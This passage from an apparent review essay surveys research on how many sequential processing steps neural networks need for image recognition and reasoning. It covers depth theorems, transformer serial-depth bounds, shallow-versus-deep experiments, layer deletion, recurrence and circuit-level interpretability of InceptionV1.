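Many people working at once can do this faster. For each press, someone writes a table of where the lift would end up from each of the three floors. Two people with neighbouring tables can then combine them into one. For example, "up, then down" takes the lift from the bottom floor back to the bottom, from the middle back to the middle, and from the top to the middle. Repeatedly combining neighbouring tables turns 1,000 tables into 500, then 250, and leaves one after ten rounds.

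A finite automaton, such as a simple model of a lift, has a limited number of states, reads symbols one at a time and changes state according to fixed rules. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that transformers can replace a long run of these steps with far fewer layers than steps. For some automata, the number of layers need not grow with the length of the input. The paper also reports that ordinary training finds these shortcuts.

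In the version with tables, each intermediate result records where a stretch of presses would take the lift from any starting floor. Nothing represents the floor the lift is on after press 437. If a network worked this way, a researcher who probed it only for successive floors could find nothing and wrongly conclude that it had memorised the answers.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that looks even more sequential. It starts at the last word of a text and makes k hops. Each hop goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current word and then moves to the word that followed it there, so each hop seems to need the result of the one before.

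But a transformer can compute the next hop from every position at once. In the following layer, each position looks up the hop stored at the place it points to, which gives the result of two hops. Another layer gives four hops, and another eight. Following k hops therefore takes about log₂ k + 2 layers, rounded down, which is 6 layers for 16 hops and 11 for 1,000. The transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained on the task needed about the depth the theory predicts and learned a similar method.

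They argue that a transformer of reasonable size can't do it with substantially fewer layers. This claim rests on a widely used but unproven conjecture that parallel machines with limited memory need a number of rounds that grows with log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size. If the conjecture holds, some tasks need more layers as they get longer, but only one more each time the chain doubles in length. A two-step question, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, would need very little depth on this account, although a language model has to find those facts in its weights rather than in the text.

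The number of steps in a person's explanation of an identification is therefore a poor guide to the number of layers a network needs. A birdwatcher might justify "osprey" with a dozen observations, each ruling out another species, but a network could check all of them in parallel.

Some chains of steps probably can't be shortened much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, there are problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time but that no circuit of low depth and reasonable size can solve. One is planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain, so the researchers expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

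### How many steps one pass allows

Besides counting steps for Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out a general limit for transformers. The opaque serial depth, meaning the longest chain of steps between readable outputs, grows no faster than

L × (log T + log D)

where L is the number of layers, T the length of the text and D the number of values that represent each position. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs: D numbers take about log₂ D rounds, and the attention module also has to add up contributions from T positions.

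Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula with the constants filled in:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

If a model has 50 layers and 4,096 values per position, and reads a text of 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words), each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, so the whole pass allows 4,100. But 65 of the 82 steps in each layer (48 + 17) come from the two logarithms, mostly from rounds of addition, so 4,100 greatly overstates how many interesting steps the model could take.

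Among openly available models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives 21,235 for one of Google's Gemma 4 models with a text of about 256,000 tokens. That figure comes from an automatic calculator. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested their own calculator on Gemma 3, its results were about 28% above their hand counts, and a similar excess would explain why the Gemma 4 figure is above 17,000.

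The same paper shows how much the result can depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces a whole passage at once and revises it over several rounds. The limit is 608,016 steps if the information passed between rounds is counted as opaque, and 23,571 if it is counted as readable. This ambiguity doesn't affect recognition in a single pass, because no information passes between rounds.

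These limits make a chain of a million steps in one pass implausible, but they don't rule out recognition that relies on three layers and barely uses the rest.

### Whether photographs have the right structure

Labelling photographs seems quite different from folding a line. After ten applications of the tent map, moving the input by about a thousandth changes the correct label from 0 to 1, whereas slightly brightening a photograph of an osprey leaves its correct label unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that Telgarsky's theorem doesn't establish that practical tasks have this structure, or that training would find the compact deep solution if they did.

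A more promising idea is that objects consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts. A bird has a head and wings, the head has a beak and eyes, and the beak has edges. *Learning Functions* shows that if a function combines the results of simpler functions, which combine the results of still simpler ones, a deep network with a matching structure needs far fewer parameters than a shallow one. One might therefore expect a network to recognize a bird by working up from edges to parts to the whole.

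*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a fully controlled artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class can produce any of m groups of high-level features. Each of those features can produce any of m groups of lower-level features, and this continues for L levels. The groups that one feature can produce are "synonyms", much as a folded wing and a spread wing are both wings. The rules are chosen at random, except that no group can come from two different features. The network must predict the class from the lowest-level features alone.

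Suppose there are eight classes, three levels (L), eight synonyms (m) for everything and two features in each group. Each input then has only eight features, but there are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks need roughly (number of classes) × mᴸ examples to learn the task, or 4,096 in this case. On a smaller version with two levels, networks with one hidden layer needed a substantial share of all possible inputs to do noticeably better than guessing. If the same holds for three levels, a shallow network would probably need millions of examples.

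To see how the deep networks solve the task, the researchers also replaced groups of features in the input with synonyms and measured how much the activity in each layer changed. In trained networks, swapping the lowest-level synonyms made hardly any difference from the second layer onwards, and synonyms at each higher level stopped mattering one layer later. The later layers kept information about which feature was present but not which version of it appeared. This is a good example of intermediate results with identifiable content, which the networks learned without anyone specifying the features.

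The number of examples has a neat explanation. A particular group of input features is slightly more common in some classes than in others, which gives the network a hint about which groups are synonyms. If v is the number of different features at each level and P the number of training examples, the relative sizes of the hint and of the random noise that hides it are approximately

hint ≈ √(mv / mᴸ)

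noise ≈ √((number of classes) × mv / P)

Setting them equal gives P = (number of classes) × mᴸ, the number of examples the networks needed in the experiments. When Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that every group was equally common in every class, the hints disappeared. The accuracy of deep networks with the right number of layers then stayed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

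*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that, under mild conditions, a deep network can learn the task from about mᴸ examples if it is trained one layer at a time and its structure matches the hierarchy. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture.

Their proof is also relevant to Dreyfus's view that hidden layers need not contain features a person would recognise. Labels alone generally don't provide enough information to recover the true rules, so each layer learns a substitute that is good enough for the next. So even a network that must work through several levels could use intermediate results that don't quite match "beak" or "wing".

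Cagnetta and colleagues apply their formula to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, they estimate that about 1,000 to 30,000 examples are needed, which is comparable to what modern networks need. The match is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that photographs have this structure, because nobody measured the number of levels or synonyms. With four levels and the same range of synonyms, the estimate would be 6,250 to about 500,000.

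### Functions too deep to learn

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) give reasons to think that depth is most useful in practice for tasks that shallow networks can already do to some extent. Their main example is built by repeatedly removing the middle part of every interval on a line, which leaves smaller and smaller intervals separated by gaps of many sizes. The network has to decide whether a point lies in an interval or a gap.

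A shallow network can do fairly well when the test points come from gaps of all sizes, because it can get the big gaps right. It does hardly better than guessing when they come only from the tiniest gaps, although a deep network with suitable weights could classify every point correctly. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that training almost never finds those weights. A network with random starting weights has too few bends to separate the tiny intervals from the tiny gaps, so it behaves like a straight line across whole groups of them. Tilting or shifting that line slightly makes as many answers worse as it makes better, so training gets no signal about how to change the weights.

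Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional version of the task. When the gaps came in all sizes, deeper networks did better, and a wide enough network of depth five made almost no errors. As more of the points came from the finest gaps, even the best networks of that depth did much worse.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that, in general, if shallow networks can't beat guessing on a task, gradient-based training won't teach it to deep networks either. This agrees with what happened when Cagnetta and colleagues removed the hints. In both cases, a deep network could learn only if simple properties of the input already revealed something about the answer. Photographs probably meet this condition, since a white underside or a stretch of water makes "osprey" a little more likely before the network has recognised any part of the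 bird.

If the conjecture is right, trained networks' ability to recognise ospreys is evidence that a shallow network could also do it to some extent. Depth would then improve accuracy or reduce the number of examples needed, and a deep network's success would not show that the task requires many steps.

It is harder to say how much accuracy a shallow network would lose on photographs. A proof that recognising ospreys needs a certain depth would require an exact definition of the function from pixels to "osprey", and we have only a large number of labelled examples. The depth separation proofs avoid this difficulty because mathematicians choose the functions and can define them exactly.

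The Random Hierarchy Model comes closer to real images, but its main results concern how many examples a network needs to learn. A shallow network that can't learn from 4,096 examples might still learn from millions, and a trained deep network can supply those examples by labelling new inputs. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) reports that shallow networks trained to imitate deep ones can perform similarly on CIFAR-10, so a network may need depth to learn a task from few examples without needing it to perform the task.

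## Experiments that take steps away

Researchers can also test how many layers recognition needs by training a network with fewer layers, or removing layers from a trained one, and counting how many pictures it labels correctly. But accuracy may drop for reasons other than the missing layers. The smaller network may have had too few neurons or been poorly trained, or removing layers may have disrupted the rest.

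Most of these experiments use one of two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as bird, frog and truck. ImageNet has 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 test pictures in a thousand classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring.

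### Shallow students of deep teachers

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones. They ran examples through a conventionally trained deep network (the teacher), recorded its scores for every label, and trained a shallow network (the student) to reproduce those scores. The scores carry more information than the correct label alone. For a picture of a frog, they might also indicate that it looks more like a bird than a truck.

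The method worked best on identifying speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. A network with one hidden layer of 8,000 neurons got 23.1% of the sounds wrong when trained on the correct labels, and 21.6% wrong when trained on the outputs of a group of nine deep networks. A network with three hidden layers and about as many weights, trained on the labels, got 21.9% wrong, so a single hidden layer could match the accuracy of three. Both kinds of training used the same recordings, so the single-layer network's higher error with labels came from how it was trained, not from a lack of neurons or layers.

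The results on CIFAR-10 were less impressive. Networks without convolution did badly at every depth, so Ba and Caruana gave the student one convolutional layer, followed by a layer of 30,000 neurons. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so it can detect a beak anywhere.) The student reached 85.8% accuracy, and its teacher, a group of four deeper networks, reached 89%. A student of the same design trained on the labels alone reached only 78.2%.

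Learning from the teacher therefore raised the student's accuracy by more than seven percentage points. The teacher provided detailed scores and labelled a million extra pictures for the student to learn from. A student's success does not show that anyone could have found its weights without training a deep network first.

Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a better teacher and a stricter comparison. Caruana was again among the authors, and this time the abstract opens by answering the title's question: "Yes, they do." The new teacher was a group of 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers and two ordinary hidden layers, and it reached 93.8%. The researchers ran an automatic search for the best training settings for each type of student, so that they could not blame a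 poor result on careless training. They also compared students with the same number of weights. With ten million weights, the accuracies were:

| Convolutional layers | Learning from labels | Learning from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 69.5% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 91.75% | 92.6% |

Each of these students also had one ordinary hidden layer.

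The type of layer mattered more than the number of layers. In student networks with 31.6 million weights and no convolution, going from one hidden layer to two raised accuracy from 70.2% to 74.3%, but students with five hidden layers reached only 71.5%. A student with one convolutional layer and one ordinary layer reached 87.7%. More convolutional layers also helped, and a student with two convolutional layers and a million weights slightly outperformed a student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million weights.

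Extra layers also soon stopped improving accuracy much. The student with four convolutional layers had five hidden layers, half as many as each network in the teacher group. It reached 92.6% accuracy, almost equal to the 92.78% of the best single network that Urban and colleagues trained. A network of the same design trained without a teacher was only about one point behind. On small pictures in ten classes, halving the depth made little difference. Two hidden layers were enough to come within about five points of the best single network, so "Yes, they do" is a fair answer if those last points matter.

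Learning from the teacher improved the shallowest convolutional student most, by 2.7 points, compared with 0.85 points for the student with four convolutional layers. This fits the idea that depth helps partly by making a function easier to learn. Urban and colleagues did not know why learning from the original labels takes extra layers.

### Twelve layers for a thousand classes

Urban and colleagues thought shallow networks were unlikely to do well on ImageNet. At the time, the most accurate ImageNet networks were residual networks, or ResNets, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. These often had 50 or 100 layers.

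In *Non-deep Networks*, Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues (2021) built ParNet, a network with only twelve layers. After a few shared layers, it splits into three streams that process the picture at different resolutions without exchanging anything, and it combines their results near the end. The largest version reached a top-1 accuracy of 78.55%, compared with 79.63% for a 101-layer ResNet that the team retrained with the same methods. Without adding layers, the team raised ParNet's accuracy to 80.72% by training it for longer, using larger pictures and averaging its scores over ten crops of each picture.

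ParNet made up for its lack of depth with width. A mid-sized version matched the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet (77.66% against 77.53%), but it had about twice as many weights and did more than three times as much arithmetic. Making a standard design shallow and wide worked less well. Twelve-layer ResNets with 39 million weights reached about 74%, while a ParNet with 36 million reached 76.6%. Most of that advantage came from the design of the individual layers, since a single-stream ParNet reached 75.83%.

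Removing nearly nine tenths of the layers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and required a manageable increase in width. The depth theorems would lead us to expect this tradeoff as long as some depth remains. Twelve layers is also close to the roughly ten stages of processing that the timing of brain responses to animal pictures seems to allow. This match is weak evidence of a similarity, because a layer of a network and a stage in the brain need not do equal amounts of work.

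Goyal and colleagues saw no sign of accuracy levelling off as they widened the network, so twelve layers may be enough to exceed 80.72% accuracy. They did not test how much further they could reduce the depth.

### Recognising a picture from its patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network that cannot assemble parts into a whole, which one might expect the last steps of recognition to do. It cannot check, for example, that a beak, a wing and a tail are in the right places to form a bird. BagNet scores each small patch of the picture for every one of the thousand classes, using nothing outside the patch. It then averages the scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average. If someone could shuffle the patches without changing their contents, the answer would stay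 the same.

BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard picture, and 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6%. The second figure equals the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, which could combine information from the whole picture. A standard 50-layer ResNet reaches about 93%, so preventing the network from relating distant parts of the picture lowered accuracy by roughly five points with the larger patches and twelve with the smaller ones.

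Because the final score is an average over patches, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches produced each answer. BagNet identified flamingos mainly by their beaks, so it tended to confuse them with other birds such as storks. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench often hold it up for a photograph. It labelled one picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like those of a green apple.

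A picture of five separate wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. The network has no state that represents how the parts fit together, so it cannot detect that the frame is missing. Its success shows that most ImageNet labels don't require such a state. An explanation of the label "flamingo" in which the network finds the parts of a bird and puts them together includes a step that BagNet doesn't perform.

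Brendel and Bethge kept most of the layers, however. BagNet is a modified 50-layer ResNet in which most layers process one position at a time instead of combining neighbouring positions. Within a patch, it could still build a beak from curves and the curves from edges. The experiment removes the top of the hierarchy, where parts are combined into whole objects.

Other networks also seem to add up local evidence, to varying degrees. Brendel and Bethge blanked out separate regions of a picture, first one at a time and then all together, and measured how much the network's score changed. If a network only adds up local evidence, the separate changes should sum to the joint change. They nearly did for VGG-16, an older network with 16 layers, when the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart. The difference was larger in deeper and more accurate networks, so at least some of their advantage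 may come from relating distant parts of the picture.

### Deleting layers from a finished network

The experiments so far trained a new network with fewer steps available. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, instead deleted parts of a network after training. They used a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has 54 two-layer modules and a few other layers. When they deleted one module, the running total passed unchanged to the next. For most modules, accuracy hardly changed. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no running total, accuracy fell to chance.

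One explanation for why a ResNet can still work after losing a layer is that information has many routes through the network. It can go through each module or around it, so 54 modules give 2⁵⁴ routes, most of which pass through about half the modules. A VGG network has only one route, so deleting a layer breaks it.

Deletions mostly destroy the long routes. Deleting ten of the 54 modules at random leaves about a tenth of the routes that pass through ten modules, but only about one in 2,800 of those that pass through 27. The network still labelled around 80% of the pictures correctly after ten deletions, but its accuracy dropped severely after twenty.

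Veit and colleagues then measured how strongly routes of different lengths contribute to training. Almost all of the signal that adjusts the first layer came through routes of 5 to 17 modules, although these are only 0.45% of all routes. To test whether the network could do without long routes, they trained another network from scratch, using 23 randomly chosen modules for each batch of pictures. The average route in training passed through 11.5 modules. This network had an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the network trained with all its modules, which is not a meaningful difference.

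That is good evidence that a 110-layer network can learn CIFAR-10 without a chain of 110 steps, but weaker evidence that the remaining modules do nothing useful. The error rate more than triples after ten deletions, from about 6% to 20%, so modules that seem dispensable one at a time clearly matter together. The network is also only approximately a set of separate routes, because each module processes the sum of what earlier modules added. Modules are nonlinear, so a module's response to that sum generally differs from the sum of its responses to each contribution.

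### Easy pictures and hard pictures

For some pictures, the answer may be clear long before the last layer. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured this with a probe that needs almost no training. At a given layer, the probe finds the 30 training pictures whose activity is most similar to the new picture's and takes a vote among their labels. A picture's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer.

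Suppose the probe predicts "heron" after the first layer, "osprey" after the second, "eagle" after the third and "osprey" from the fourth layer on, and the network's final output is "osprey". The prediction depth is four rather than two, because the probe's prediction differs from the output again at the third layer.

The researchers used three kinds of network and four collections of pictures. Pictures that looked typical of their class tended to have a low prediction depth, while confusing or mislabelled ones had a high one. Some pictures, such as a clear one of a clock, had a depth of zero, meaning that comparing raw pixels already gave the network's final answer. The average depth was lowest for a collection of clothing pictures and highest for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in a hundred classes. Depths agreed well across training runs and fairly well across types of network,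 so they depend at least partly on the pictures themselves.

Baldock and colleagues also trained 250 networks on different random portions of the data. When a new picture had a low prediction depth, the networks mostly agreed on its label and were more likely to be correct. When the depth was high, their answers depended much more on which pictures they had trained on.

For the easiest pictures, comparison with stored examples is enough, even without features. This is relevant to the theory, which the Dreyfus brothers rejected, that experts compare a new case with stored ones. But the probe stores the examples, and the network may reach the same answer in some other way. A low prediction depth means that the information needed for the answer is available early, in a form that a simple method can read, but the network still runs its remaining layers.

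### How much depth a trained network uses

A trained network's effective depth is the number of successive layers its answer depends on, and it can be much lower than the total number of layers. Veit and colleagues suggested that this was true of ResNets, and researchers have since asked whether it is also true of transformers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 language models. In their main experiment, they skipped one layer of the largest Llama model in the study while it processed school mathematics problems, and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the running sum of layer outputs. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, although both changed the model's prediction by about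 the same amount.

The later layers therefore do useful work but depend only weakly on one another. If they were completely independent, they could run at the same time, and the longest chain of dependent layers would be much shorter than the layer count. The team also converted the running total at each layer directly into a prediction of the next word. From about the middle of the model, these predictions became steadily more like the final one, which is consistent with the second half mainly adjusting an answer that was already forming.

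Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder questions use more layers, either in questions that combine different numbers of facts or in mathematics problems of different difficulty. They also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one. Each layer of the deeper model best matched the layer at the same relative position in the shallow one, so the deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers.

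This is fairly good evidence that much of the available depth is not used for long chains, but it doesn't show that there are no chains. Most of the main results come from ten mathematics problems, and the team found some pairs of layers in which the later one builds directly on the earlier one. Such a short chain could matter to an answer without much affecting an average over whole layers.

It is also easy to underestimate effective depth by measuring how similar the layers are. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate a single number from how quickly the running total becomes less similar to its earlier states. Suppose that each of a model's L layers adds something completely unrelated to what the others add. The number is then

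2L / (L + 1)

which is about 1.94 for 32 layers and never reaches 2, however many layers there are. The running total keeps everything that earlier layers added, so it looks similar from one layer to the next even when every layer contributes something new. Fifteen of the sixteen language models that Gahtan and colleagues measured scored even lower than this formula gives. They attribute most of the gap to layers that push the total in related directions, and do not take it as evidence that the models leave depth unused.

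In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether layers of an image transformer that look similar also do similar work. They noticed that the network divides into a few consecutive groups of layers with similar activity. They then trained a replacement for the whole network in which each group became a single block, applied repeatedly. The replacement had to reproduce the original's activity at every layer and its final output.

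With only two different blocks, the replacement was 96% as accurate on ImageNet as DINOv2, a widely used image network. With three, it was 98% as accurate. The team also swapped layers within the original network. Swapping layers within the same group preserved accuracy, but swapping layers between groups made it collapse.

The replacement takes as many steps as the original, so this experiment reduces the number of different operations but not the length of the chain. Repeated refinement seems to describe most of the process better than a sequence in which each layer has its own job, such as finding edges in layer 3, beaks in layer 4 and birds in layer 5. Two blocks can hardly have that many separate jobs, although the same block can do different things when its input changes. Jacobs and colleagues also found that when they disturbed the activity slightly, later layers tended to correct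 it. But the part of the network that collects information about the whole picture still changed direction sharply in the late layers.

### Giving recognition more time

A network that applies the same block repeatedly is recurrent, meaning that activity can return to the same neurons, as it does in the brain. Kreiman and Serre explain in *Beyond the feedforward sweep* that one can "unfold" a recurrent network into an ordinary deep one by drawing a new copy of the layer for each repetition. The two do the same computation, but the recurrent version needs fewer neurons and can run for longer when a picture is hard to recognize.

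The brain's first response to a picture is mostly feed-forward, takes roughly 150 milliseconds, and is followed by slower feedback. Researchers try to cut off this feedback with backward masking, in which they replace the picture with visual noise about 50 to 100 milliseconds after it appears. People can still do many quick recognition tasks, but masking makes partly hidden objects harder to recognise. This suggests that the first response is enough for easy cases. Kreiman and Serre warn that the division between the two phases is only approximate, and some researchers dispute that masking interrupts feedback.

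They also describe an experiment by Eberhardt and colleagues on judging whether a picture contains an animal. Classifiers that used the later layers of image networks were more accurate than those that used earlier ones. But classifiers that used the middle layers best matched the answers of people under time pressure. People in a hurry may therefore use less processing than a full deep network provides.

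In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues looked for the effect of extra processing time in the brain. They collected hundreds of images that monkeys and people could recognise but feed-forward networks could not, and recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The object could be decoded from activity there about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for others that the monkeys recognised equally well. At 10 milliseconds a stage, that is enough time for about three more stages. Very deep networks and recurrent networks with few layers both predicted the late activity better than shallower feed-forward networks did. Adding layers may therefore have a similar effect to adding time.

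A year later, Courtney Spoerer and colleagues built recurrent networks that stop when their confidence in a label passes a threshold. A higher threshold made the networks slower and more accurate, and at any threshold they spent longer on harder pictures. The time they took on each picture also predicted human reaction times better than the feed-forward networks in the comparison did.

In these networks, recognition ends at a threshold the researchers set. Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023), in *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition*, asked whether such a network settles by itself once it has the right answer. They trained recurrent networks to label pictures in 100 classes at each of ten time steps. The activity kept changing after the label was correct, and it changed as much for pictures the network already labelled correctly as for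 those it still got wrong. The changes shrank over time, but they also shrank in untrained networks, so the shrinking was not a sign that the network had finished.

For pictures that the network would get right only later, the initial activity was weaker and closer to the boundary between two labels, and it already leaned somewhat towards the correct one. A change of ordinary size could therefore move it across the boundary. Thorat and colleagues found that the size of the changes did not mark the moment of recognition.

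Some visual tasks benefit much more from repetition. In the Pathfinder task, a network has to determine whether a line connects two dots in a picture full of other lines. Feed-forward networks need more layers as the lines get longer. Linsley and colleagues found that a recurrent network with a single layer outperformed all the feed-forward networks they tested. However, a need for many steps in tracing a line is not evidence that naming an object also requires them, because the tasks are different.

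### What accuracy leaves open

If a network with fewer steps can still do a task, the task needs at most that many steps. This upper limit is about five hidden layers for sorting small photographs into ten classes, and about twelve layers for ImageNet if the standard is the accuracy of a good ResNet. The limit may well be lower for the easiest pictures, and future designs could lower any of these figures.

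Accuracy is much less informative about what the remaining steps compute. Brendel and Bethge also rearranged photographs to preserve local textures but not overall shapes. VGG-16 labelled 90.1% of the original pictures correctly and 79.4% of the rearranged ones, many of which people found very hard to recognise. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have revealed how little it relied on shape. Similarly, ParNet's twelve layers could reach their accuracy by building a bird from its parts or by detecting hundreds of textures and adding up the evidence.

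## What is found inside image-recognition networks

Researchers can check whether a network builds a bird from its parts by looking at the connections between its neurons. InceptionV1, a 22-layer convolutional network that a Google team built in 2014 to label ImageNet photographs, is one of the most closely examined image networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) summarise thousands of hours of work on individual neurons and conclude that a typical neuron, or at least a typical direction in a layer's activity, responds to something a person can describe. If they are right, InceptionV1 is evidence against the testable version of Dreyfus's claim, which is that the hidden layers of trained networks generally work without describable features.

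### A car detector built from windows, bodies and wheels

One neuron past the middle of InceptionV1 responds strongly to cars. Three of its inputs come from neurons in the previous layer that respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. The car neuron takes input from one region of the picture at a time, and each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each position in the region. A wheel can therefore raise or lower the car neuron's response, depending on where in the region it appears.

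Olah and colleagues found that windows raise the neuron's activation when they are at the top of the region and lower it when they are at the bottom. Wheels do the opposite, and a car body raises the activation most when it is low in the region.

In a much simplified version of the real weights, windows add 1 at the top and subtract 1 at the bottom, wheels do the reverse, and a car body adds 1 anywhere. An upright car scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The same car upside down scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the neuron outputs as zero. The neuron combines which parts are present with where they are, whereas BagNet ignores the position of its patches.

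The network calculates the car neuron's activation from these weights, so more activity in the wheel neuron at the bottom of the region must raise the car neuron's total. But we can't tell from the weights alone whether the "wheel" neuron responds to wheels or to any dark ring, how often the three inputs outweigh the many smaller ones, or whether a label such as "sports car" depends on the car neuron at all.

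The published weights are also slightly simplified. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate layer. For these, the researchers multiplied the weights into that layer by the weights out of it, which leaves out the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

A longer circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. Over three of those layers, InceptionV1 has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right, and the two inhibit each other at each step. Neurons in the last layer respond to either pathway, so they detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to a jumble of fur, eyes and snout regardless of direction. They note that some information about head parts also reaches the later neurons by more direct routes.

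Olah and colleagues planned to test this account by editing the network's weights. Until someone does, the circuit describes how the dog neurons are connected, but not how much the network's labels depend on those neurons.

### Testing a curve detector

Detectors for simple shapes are easier to test than detectors for dogs, because curves are easy to draw. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges in a particular orientation, and together they cover most orientations.

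One of the researchers' tools was feature visualisation, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture to maximise a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, the result was always a picture of curves, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing different kinds of picture.

In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a good reason not to rely on such pictures alone. They built networks with an extra circuit that detects whether an input is a natural photograph or an optimised picture, and changes what a neuron responds to accordingly. They could then make the visualisation look like almost anything while the network still processed photographs normally. They also found that ordinary networks process optimised pictures very differently from natural ones, so the concern applies to InceptionV1 even though nobody had tampered with it in this way. A visualisation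 establishes that a certain picture activates a neuron, but not that similar content activates it in photographs.

Photographs are harder to interpret, because they contain many things at once. Many of the pictures that most strongly activated one curve neuron showed clocks, so the neuron could have been a clock detector. Without seeing how strongly each picture had activated the neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand into those with a suitable curve, an imperfect curve, a curve in a very different orientation, or no curve. Nearly all of the strongest activations came from pictures with curves.

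However, the neuron is active for only about 11% of the image regions it examines, and usually only weakly. Pictures that Cammarata had put in the "curve" or "imperfect curve" groups account for 55% of its total activity. The researchers think the rest comes from labelling errors and noisy pictures that activate the neuron by mistake. When they used feature visualisation to see what had activated the neuron in some of the unexplained pictures, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Their explanation therefore depends on the tool that Geirhos and colleagues criticise.

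Drawings provide better evidence because they can show a curve without an object such as a clock. Simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles activated it less, but their effect grew as the researchers rounded them off. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron, its activation fell and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. These tests change the input and measure the neuron's response, so they are causal evidence that curves activate it.

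They also found that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or bend could change the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The term "curve detector" therefore accurately describes what the neuron usually does, but isn't precise enough to predict how it will respond to a given picture.

The weights provide separate evidence. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, and the positive weights from one of these to a later detector with the same orientation are arranged in a curve. At each point along that curve, earlier neurons that detect a piece running in the right direction increase the later neuron's activation. Pieces that bend the opposite way reduce it.

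In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this understanding to set the weights of replacement neurons by hand instead of training them. The replacements responded to drawn curves much as the trained neurons did over a range of sizes and orientations, so the method the researchers had read from the weights is sufficient to produce this behaviour. The trained neurons might also do something else, since they have many small weights whose role the researchers don't understand. Matching them on drawings is also easier than matching them on every photograph the network might receive.

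InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, and later neurons use them to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. This is good evidence that the network works in several steps, with intermediate results that can be described. The tests on these neurons do not measure how much the final label depends on any one of them.

Some features can be described even though a person would not have thought of them. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth pattern on the other, which probably help it find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. These neurons surprised the researchers and at first puzzled them. The neurons are evidence against the idea that hidden layers can't be described, but they also support the Dreyfus brothers' suspicion that a network need not divide up a problem as people do.

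The brothers also argued that hidden features would not be stable. Olah and colleagues found both curve detectors and these boundary detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet, and saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They call this evidence anecdotal. It suggests that simple features are fairly stable, but gives little indication of whether more complex ones, such as "car" or "dog head", are.

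### Neurons that respond to cats and cars

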